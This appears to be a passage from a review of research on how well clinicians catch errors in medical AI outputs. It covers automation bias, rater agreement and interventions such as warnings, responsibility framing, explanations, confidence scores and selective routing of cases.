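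The reason a physician accepted a wrong diagnosis matters to a hospital deciding how to respond, because a warning about AI in particular will not help much if physicians accept wrong advice from people just as readily.

The trial also cannot show whether AI training reduced automation bias, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done worse. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless interprets the trial as evidence that the training made no difference.

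In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists with different amounts of experience read mammograms with AI suggestions for the BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Whether the AI was right significantly affected the radiologists' ratings at every level of experience, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). But the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, so it is hard to know how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

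A later mammography study tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is better evidence of how over-reliance happens, because the suggestion seems to have changed how thoroughly the readers searched as well as what they concluded. But a colleague wrongly calling a mammogram clear might have the same effect.

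### Noticing that a tool has become unreliable

A reviewer who misses individual errors might still realise, after a run of them, that something is wrong with the tool. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised experiment on this, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Neely (2026) summarises its results in *A human in the loop is not a control*. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

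The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its output, and their detection rate was about 58%. Most of them failed to report that the tool had deteriorated, even though as a group they were rejecting more than half of its outputs. Judging a case and judging a tool seem to be separate skills. The 58% may also overstate how well the physicians detected errors, because guessing would have scored 50% if there were only two possible answers.

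The same physicians who trusted the AI too much when it was useless trusted it too little in the first block, when it was right 90% of the time. They were right only about 81% of the time, so even if they caught none of the AI's errors, they must have wrongly overridden at least one in ten of its correct outputs.

One group of physicians used cognitive forcing, a step that makes the reviewer think before accepting an output. They formed their own view of each heart sound before they saw the AI's answer. This step did not improve their performance. In the final block they scored 52%, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

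One possible reason is that when physicians commit to an answer first, an AI that is always wrong contradicts every correct answer and confirms some of the mistaken ones. If that explains the result, cognitive forcing might work better with an AI that is usually right. The experiment is too small and unusual to settle the matter. It tested one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the tool failed far more abruptly than most tools do in practice. Neely notes that the researchers call it initial evidence. Because the AI's reliability only went down, tiredness could also explain some of the decline in participants' accuracy.

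Doctors might notice an unreliable tool more easily if they learned what happened to each patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with a made-up disease and drug. They recruited doctors through an online survey platform and showed each one 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

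The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment, but the doctors' average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

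In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the patients the AI had labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. The AI labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the ratings, but not for all of the overestimate, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway.

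Following the labels also kept the doctors from collecting evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Similarly, a hospital that acts on every alert never finds out what would have happened to those patients if it hadn't acted. The doctors in the experiment could still have seen that the labels were wrong by comparing the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

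Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable explanation, that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. These doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. This is a reasonable defence of the early treatment decisions but a weaker one of the effectiveness ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

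The experiments also give Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection some support. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, in which they had not explicitly attributed the labels to AI. In the first experiment with doctors, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was had a significant effect on how often they gave the treatment. If they were deferring to the labels because a machine had produced them, those who trusted the machine more should have followed it more closely. Self-reported attitudes are an imperfect measure of trust, but the simplest reading is that people tend to believe labels regardless of their source.

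### Errors in drafted text

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area would notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Each physician reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as necessary and "sent" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

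In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five flagged a child's ketoacidosis. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

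Many of the physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. At least 65% missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would count these drafts as successes.

The simulation had no comparison group, so it provides limited evidence about the AI's influence. Some physicians might also have overlooked the blood clot when writing their own reply. But writing a reply from scratch requires a physician to read the patient's message and decide what it means, while a physician given a fluent draft can easily check its wording instead.

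Junior clinicians did even worse in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, or invented statements, in medical information written by GPT-4o, according to Ashoo. About 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher, which suggests that reviewers cannot be relied on to focus on the most serious errors. More experienced doctors might do better.

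Human review worked much better on notes produced by speech recognition, where it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to a finding cited in *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes. This task suits a human reviewer unusually well, because someone who dictated a note knows what it should contain, and a wrongly transcribed word often makes no sense. The reviewer of an AI-written answer may have no independent knowledge of the subject, and the errors are as fluent as the rest. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

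### Whether reviewers agree on what is wrong

The errors planted in the patient messages were fairly clear-cut. For the many medical judgments that are not clear-cut, the measured detection rate depends on who decides what counts as wrong.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, though it is weak evidence about how well clinicians review AI. It studied the use of non-experts to label images for training AI, and its participants were 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training. The students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without it, in sessions four weeks apart. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier's answers matched the labels in a public dataset for 35 of the 50. In the AI session, the students gave their own answer before seeing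 the classifier's answer, its stated confidence and a heatmap of the regions that influenced it. They could then change their answer.

Measured against the public labels, the students were 60.4% accurate without the AI and 65.3% with it. Seeing the AI's answer turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the original labels. They judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and in the main analysis that increase could have been due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 ambiguous images.

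The students' measured skill as reviewers also depended on the answer key. By the public labels, their detection rate was 48% and their wrongful override rate was 27%, and they did worse than the classifier alone (65.3% against 70%). By the experts' grades on the 27 clear images, their detection rate was 65% and their wrongful override rate was 15%, and they did better than the classifier (80.8% against 77.8%). Part of the difference comes from leaving out the ambiguous images. A program that called all 27 remaining knees diseased would also have scored 77.8%. Still, a hospital could reach opposite conclusions from the same answers about whether review was worthwhile, depending on which answer key it used.

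Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the experts' answer key was the correct one. The three experts often disagreed before they discussed the images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale for osteoarthritis. Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that give the same answer, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if raters answered at random with the same overall mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

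Suppose ten people judge whether an AI's decision contains an error, and seven say yes and three say no. The seven form 21 pairs that agree and the three form three more, so 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. P is the average of this figure over all the decisions. If 70% of all the answers are yes, Pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed hospital admissions step by step and had AI systems decide what to do at each step based on the information available so far. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds all rated the same 50 decisions from heart patients' admissions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was clinically unacceptable.

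A kappa of 0.28 is low, but it does not show how often two annotators disagreed. If 70% of answers were yes and the rest no, a random pair would have agreed 70% of the time. If 90% were yes, the same kappa would mean 87% agreement, because chance agreement alone would be 82%. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few dissenters can reduce kappa a lot.

The choice of decisions probably also lowered the figure. An AI judge had flagged all 50 as errors, so the annotators saw no unflagged decisions, on which they might have agreed easily. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement on individual decisions was also low in the main study, where groups of three annotators rated complete admissions, including decisions the AI judge had not flagged. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.28 for the validity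 of individual decisions and 0.23 for harm. Clinicians seem to agree fairly well on what illness a patient had and much less on whether an individual decision was a mistake.

This limits how well a hospital can measure its own reviewers. One physician may consider an override a correction while another considers it wrongful. Chen and colleagues had senior physicians settle the most serious disagreements, but this does not show that other senior physicians would have agreed.

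### From planted errors to practice

The detection rates that can be worked out from these experiments vary widely, as do the shares of outputs that were wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed diagnostic advice | 22 physicians | 50% | about 62%, estimated from averages |
| Heart sounds, final block | 48 physicians | 100% | about 58% |
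| Drafted patient messages | 20 primary care physicians | 22% | 33% |
| Knee X-rays, public labels | 51 students | 30% | 48% |
| Knee X-rays, experts' grades | the same students | 22% | 65% |

When researchers randomly choose which physicians receive a wrong AI recommendation, they can attribute the difference in results to the recommendation. This is harder to do with hospital records, because a real AI's mistakes tend to occur in unusual cases that doctors may also find difficult.

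Researchers plant so many errors to limit how much each participant has to review. In the message simulation, each physician reviewed four faulty drafts, for a total of 80 reviews. If only 2% of the drafts had been faulty, each physician would have had to review 200 drafts to see four faulty ones.

Experiments with high error rates are a poor guide to how reviewers perform with a tool that is usually right. Rare errors are easier to miss, so reviewers may well catch a smaller share of them in practice. Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their simulation, the mostly sound drafts "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", as Medical Economics quotes them. Physicians in an experiment may also be unusually alert because they know they are being studied. But they have no real patient to worry about, so some may take less care than they would at work.

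Written cases also leave out the patient, as in the diagnosis trials, and the nurse or pharmacist who might catch the error later. Some experiments may therefore underestimate how often someone catches an error, even if they overestimate how often the first reviewer does.

The planted errors may also differ from the errors newer models make. The Qazi trial planted wrong diagnostic information, but newer models often reach the right diagnosis and still make unsafe decisions along the way. Chen and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital admissions they replayed. In 35.2% of those, it made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Across the systems they tested on these admissions, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action. Only the message simulation came close to testing whether reviewers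 notice an omission.

Most of these experiments also leave out the wrongful override rate. Biro and colleagues' results show how many faulty drafts got through, but not how many good drafts the physicians made worse. Figures from practice are rare, but Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation, so clinicians stopped at most 42% of them.

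## Attempts to make clinicians' review more effective

A change to the review process is useful if reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without overriding many more of its correct outputs, or if they accept more correct outputs without missing more errors. General suspicion of AI does neither, so researchers have tried more specific changes, such as changing the order in which the clinician and the AI assess a case or the information shown beside each output.

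The randomised trials of warnings, responsibility and the order of work all used written case vignettes. They measured the answers clinicians gave on a screen and did not follow any patients.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

A clinician who reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. This should raise the detection rate, because a wrong output will often conflict with the clinician's own judgment. It could also raise the wrongful override rate if clinicians become attached to their first answer.

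In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall, but this difference could easily be chance because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. They scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer most likely to affect a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

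The result is better evidence of how well physicians use an AI's good advice than of whether they would catch its errors. Nobody planted errors in the AI's output, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so a physician who copied it would have done well. With a less accurate model, the same readiness to follow the AI could have lowered the AI-first group's scores.

The AI-second arrangement also let physicians influence the model, because they pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. A physician who sees this agreement may mistake it for confirmation. Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer from the model until it has finished its own.

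Other studies also give little support to the idea that judging first improves review. Cognitive forcing of this kind did not help in the heart-sound experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. This reluctance would protect patients from some AI errors, but it would also lead pathologists to reject good advice.

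Agreement between the AI and a reviewer can also be a problem, because it may make the reviewer more confident even when both are wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings. Their confidence changed in 19.2% and usually rose. Some of that increase may have come from looking at the images twice, since no group reread the mammograms without AI.

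Readers do not always defer to an opinion they see first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI, the reverse of what automation bias predicts. The AI-first arrangement was still less accurate overall (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen setting the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers.

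Physicians took somewhat longer when they judged a case before seeing the AI's output. Everett and colleagues recorded an average of 688 seconds per case when the AI came second and 631 seconds when it came first, a difference that could be due to chance. After they excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. For a physician who sees 20 patients a day, that adds about half an hour, with no demonstrated gain in accuracy over the AI-first arrangement.

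### Warnings beside each recommendation

A warning can improve review if it appears mostly on wrong outputs, because reviewers then know which outputs to check more closely. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't give them that information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of flawed diagnostic advice. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

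Half of the physicians also saw two cues, or "nudges". One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set expectations. The other was a traffic-light rating of the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

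Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result among the three trials, since half of the recommendations were known to be wrong. But the overall difference combines results for flawed and sound recommendations, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors rather than from accepting good advice more readily. It also does not show which cue worked, because physicians saw both or neither.

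The traffic light is in effect a second AI review, and its value depends on whether the rating models can recognise errors. A model may spot errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than errors it would make itself. The planned panel included GPT-5.1, the model family that had produced the recommendations, and a model that makes a mistake may well rate the same mistake highly. If the panel can reliably identify wrong recommendations, it would also make sense to correct or withhold them before a physician sees them.

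Warnings also become less informative when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, 90% of red lights are justified. If only 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 18 justified red lights and 98 false alarms. Physicians might soon learn to ignore the red lights if 84% of them are false alarms.

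A coloured light takes a moment to read, and most of the time goes to investigating what it flags. The registration allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, with no patient in the room. A physician with less time might see the same red light and not act on it.

### Telling clinicians who is responsible

Hospitals often rely on the principle that the clinician remains fully responsible for the decision. In theory, this makes reviewers more careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, compared this principle with two alternatives and a control group. They recruited doctors through an online platform in China, excluded nine who failed attention checks, and analysed the answers of 96, with 24 in each group.

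Each doctor diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, saw advice and reasoning from GPT-5.2, and could then revise any answer that differed from the AI's. One group had read that doctors bore full responsibility, and another had read that doctors and the AI's developers shared it equally. Doctors in the "dynamic" group saw a reminder about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

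| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference to accuracy. The interval around the estimate runs from about 9 points worse than the control group to 10 points better, so the trial cannot rule out a useful effect, but it provides no evidence that a statement of responsibility improves review. The equal-responsibility group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, although the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was clearly larger.

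The dynamic group's 12.5-point gain over the control group was statistically significant, and the method is attractive because doctors have to think further only when they disagree with the AI. But the trial doesn't show whether doctors detected more AI errors, because Liu and Wu planted no errors and did not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it answered most of the examination cases correctly, the easiest way for doctors to gain 12.5 points would be to accept its corrections more often, which would mean a lower wrongful override rate.

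That explanation does not fit the equal-responsibility group. Both the equal-responsibility and dynamic groups revised their answers more often than the control group, but the equal-responsibility group ended up less accurate and the dynamic group more accurate. Perhaps the dynamic reminders helped doctors choose which answers to revise. With 24 doctors per group and ten cases each, some of the difference may also be due to chance. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, so the proposed mechanism is a guess.

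A reminder at each disagreement does nothing when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Liu and Wu did not report timings. They warn that doctors might tire of the reminders, but a session of ten cases was too short to show this.

### Explaining single outputs

An explanation should help a reviewer in two ways. Bad reasons could help the reviewer detect a wrong output, and good reasons could persuade the reviewer not to override a surprising but correct one. Both effects require that explanations of wrong outputs look different from explanations of correct ones, and that reviewers notice the difference.

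Jabbour and colleagues tested image-based explanations of AI predictions in an experiment that *JAMA* published in 2023, before clinicians commonly used language models. They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw the explanations.

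Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore failed to protect clinicians from a faulty model, which was the purpose for which regulators had recommended them. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour attributes the difficulty to having to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

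Later studies of image explanations have mostly found small effects on accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlights of the regions that influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

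Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, which doctors may find easier to check than a coloured patch on a scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected.

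| What radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

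(The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but the adherence figures do not support this well. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or no explanation. They were more likely to follow correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, so it may have led to fewer mistaken overrides without helping them catch more errors.

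Step-by-step prompting also made GPT-4 more accurate, so this group received better advice. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step format. But the benefit was no longer statistically significant among cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though advice may have had less potential to affect the results in those cases. The trial is good evidence that the format as a whole helped, but only weak evidence about why.

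The list of five diagnoses clearly made errors harder to detect. This was a surprise, because doctors learn to make such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. The comparison rests on few errors, though, since GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

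Other research has found that explanations can make output more persuasive without making it more reliable. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. They add that a model's written reasoning may justify an answer after the fact and omit what led to it. In that case, a reviewer who finds the reasoning sound has usefully checked an argument for the diagnosis, but not how the model reached it.

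Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text with 22 general practitioners on simulated lung cases. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and preferred it to the other formats, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Their average accuracy was already at least 95%, so no format could have improved it much.

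*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) similarly found that its tool significantly increased the confidence of 16 clinicians but not their accuracy. Extra confidence helps if the clinician is right, but it makes a mistaken clinician less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Review time depends on the format. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, against 63 for the standard output, so each case took about two more minutes to read at a careful 60 words a minute, or half a minute more at an ordinary pace. Flowcharts took the longest in Chu and colleagues' experiment. The copilot did not change overall time.

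Clinicians can save time by opening explanations only when they need them. An HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* expected to look at one if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. This is sensible, but like the responsibility reminder, it does not help clinicians catch mistakes they share with the AI.

### Whether validation should replace explanation

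Some critics conclude that hospitals should stop asking for explanations of single outputs and instead ask for proof that the tool works. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) states the central objection, which is that an explanation added after the fact cannot certify an individual decision. The explanation may be inaccurate, or it may accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. Validation avoids this problem by counting right and wrong outputs. Medicine already accepts some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

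Many clinicians seem comfortable with that standard. A doctor in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, wanted to judge it like any other test, asking "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity". Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also stressed error rates, reproducibility and proper clinical studies.

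The reply is that validation measures a tool's performance across a group of patients, while a reviewer has to decide about one. If testing shows that a tool is right 95% of the time, the reviewer knows how suspicious to be on average, but not which outputs are wrong. An explanation might help identify the errors, for example by showing that the AI relied on a test result the reviewer knows is outdated.

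*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that the need for explanation depends on the risk. Low-risk screening could rely on accurate but opaque tools, while high-risk treatment would require a full justification. The paper proposes holding AI to the same standard of explanation as human reasoning, which does not require an account of every computational step.

The critics are right that an explanation is no substitute for testing. High stakes alone don't justify explanations either, because they make a good explanation more valuable but a persuasive wrong one more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, warns that most explanation methods make a system appear more interpretable than it is. It recommends telling users a system's purpose, limits, uncertainty and evidence, so that they can decide whether to trust, check or reject its output.

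Developers could reconcile the two positions by validating the explanations too. They would compare reviewers' decisions with and without the explanation, on both correct and incorrect outputs, and keep the explanation only if it improved those decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes such a study, in which explanations helped clinicians overall to agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The image explanations in the *JAMA* experiment would have failed this test as a safeguard, and GPT-4's list of five diagnoses would have made decisions worse.

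### Showing how confident the system is

Confidence displays are meant to give the reviewer evidence about the individual case, as a percentage that takes almost no time to read. If the AI gives a diagnosis with 60% confidence, the reviewer should examine it more closely than one given with 99%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores.

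Stated confidence has to be well calibrated, which means that outputs given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Many language models have been overconfident. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no correlation between several models' stated certainty and their accuracy, and 88.4% of the answers with the worst score came with high confidence. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

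A confidence score must be calibrated to be interpretable, but calibration alone does not make it useful. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every output is perfectly calibrated, yet clinicians cannot use its scores to tell which outputs are wrong. A useful score must also be lower for wrong outputs than for correct ones.

An uncertainty score helps only if reviewers act on it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores beside an AI's classifications of blood cells, yet they agreed with 12 of 30 incorrect predictions. Adding explanations of the uncertainty reduced their confidence in wrong predictions that the system had marked as uncertain, but not in those it had marked as certain. The study was small, but the problem is general, because reviewers cannot use a confidence display to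 spot errors that the system makes confidently.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a clinician

A radiologist in the prostate cancer interviews complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". One remedy is to have the system withhold suggestions when its confidence is low. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that this also saves clinicians time, because they have to verify every suggestion they see, including the bad ones.

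Withholding predictions can mislead clinicians, however. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the approach with 259 clinicians. Some worked without AI, some saw all of its predictions, and some saw its predictions except for a set that researchers had chosen mostly because they were wrong. Withholding those predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives (missed conditions). According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in 2025, apparently in the same experiment, that clinicians who were told the model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. Withholding predictions could therefore reduce errors overall and still increase harm.

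A more radical approach lets the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and sends only the rest to a clinician. This gives up human review for most patients, but it can make the remaining review worthwhile. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, having this reviewer check every case removes 20 errors and adds about 48, which raises the total from 50 to about 78.

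Now suppose the reviewer sees only the 200 cases the AI is least certain about, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. The reviewer removes 14 errors and adds about 8, so the total falls to about 44 with a fifth of the work. If the AI's confidence doesn't help predict its errors, the 200 cases contain only about ten of them. The reviewer then removes four and adds between nine and ten, so the total rises to about 56.

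Two quantities describe how well such a system works:

coverage = outputs the AI decides alone ÷ all outputs

selective risk = wrong outputs among those the AI decides alone ÷ all outputs it decides alone

A hospital sets a confidence threshold, and the system acts alone when its confidence exceeds that threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the share of cases the system handles alone (coverage) and should also reduce its error rate on those cases (selective risk), provided that more confident outputs are more often right.

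Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that this condition failed badly for eight freely downloadable models that interpret images. The models classified single slices of brain MRI scans by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence level for each answer. On scans from 150 patients previously treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any model. At a permitted error rate of 10%, one model could decide 24.4% of slices alone, and the others at most 2.5%. These figures are generous because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing which answers were correct.

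The models' confidence depended more on which answer they gave than on whether it was right. Gemma-4-12B, for example, averaged 97% confidence when it reported an abnormality and 90.5% when it reported none, and each average was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Recalibration cannot fix this if it keeps the scores in the same order. It can lower them to match the model's accuracy more closely, but a threshold will still select the same cases.

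The test population also mattered. On healthy volunteers, two models could meet a target without referring any slices to a clinician, but they were among the worst at finding abnormalities in the patients. A model that rarely reports abnormalities will appear very safe when tested on people who have none. All eight models were weak at the task, and models that analyse whole scans may do much better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for testing confidence scores on local patients than for rejecting selective routing.

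Better routing methods train a separate program to choose who should handle each case. *MPD²-Router* (2026) cites CoDoC, a 2023 system that improved diagnostic accuracy and reduced workload in screening by choosing between an AI's result and the usual clinical process. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), Sun, Strong and Noble added another option, a radiologist who sees the AI's advice. They tested the method on existing readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance.

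The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. A router that chose among these three options for each case reached 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of cases. A router that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

A version of the router that received only which of 14 possible findings was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did as well as versions that also received the AI's output. The gain therefore seems to come from dividing the work by type of finding, not from recognising uncertain cases. A hospital could easily adopt this division, but it would save less time than promised. If the AI handles one finding on an X-ray and a radiologist another, the radiologist still has to open the image.

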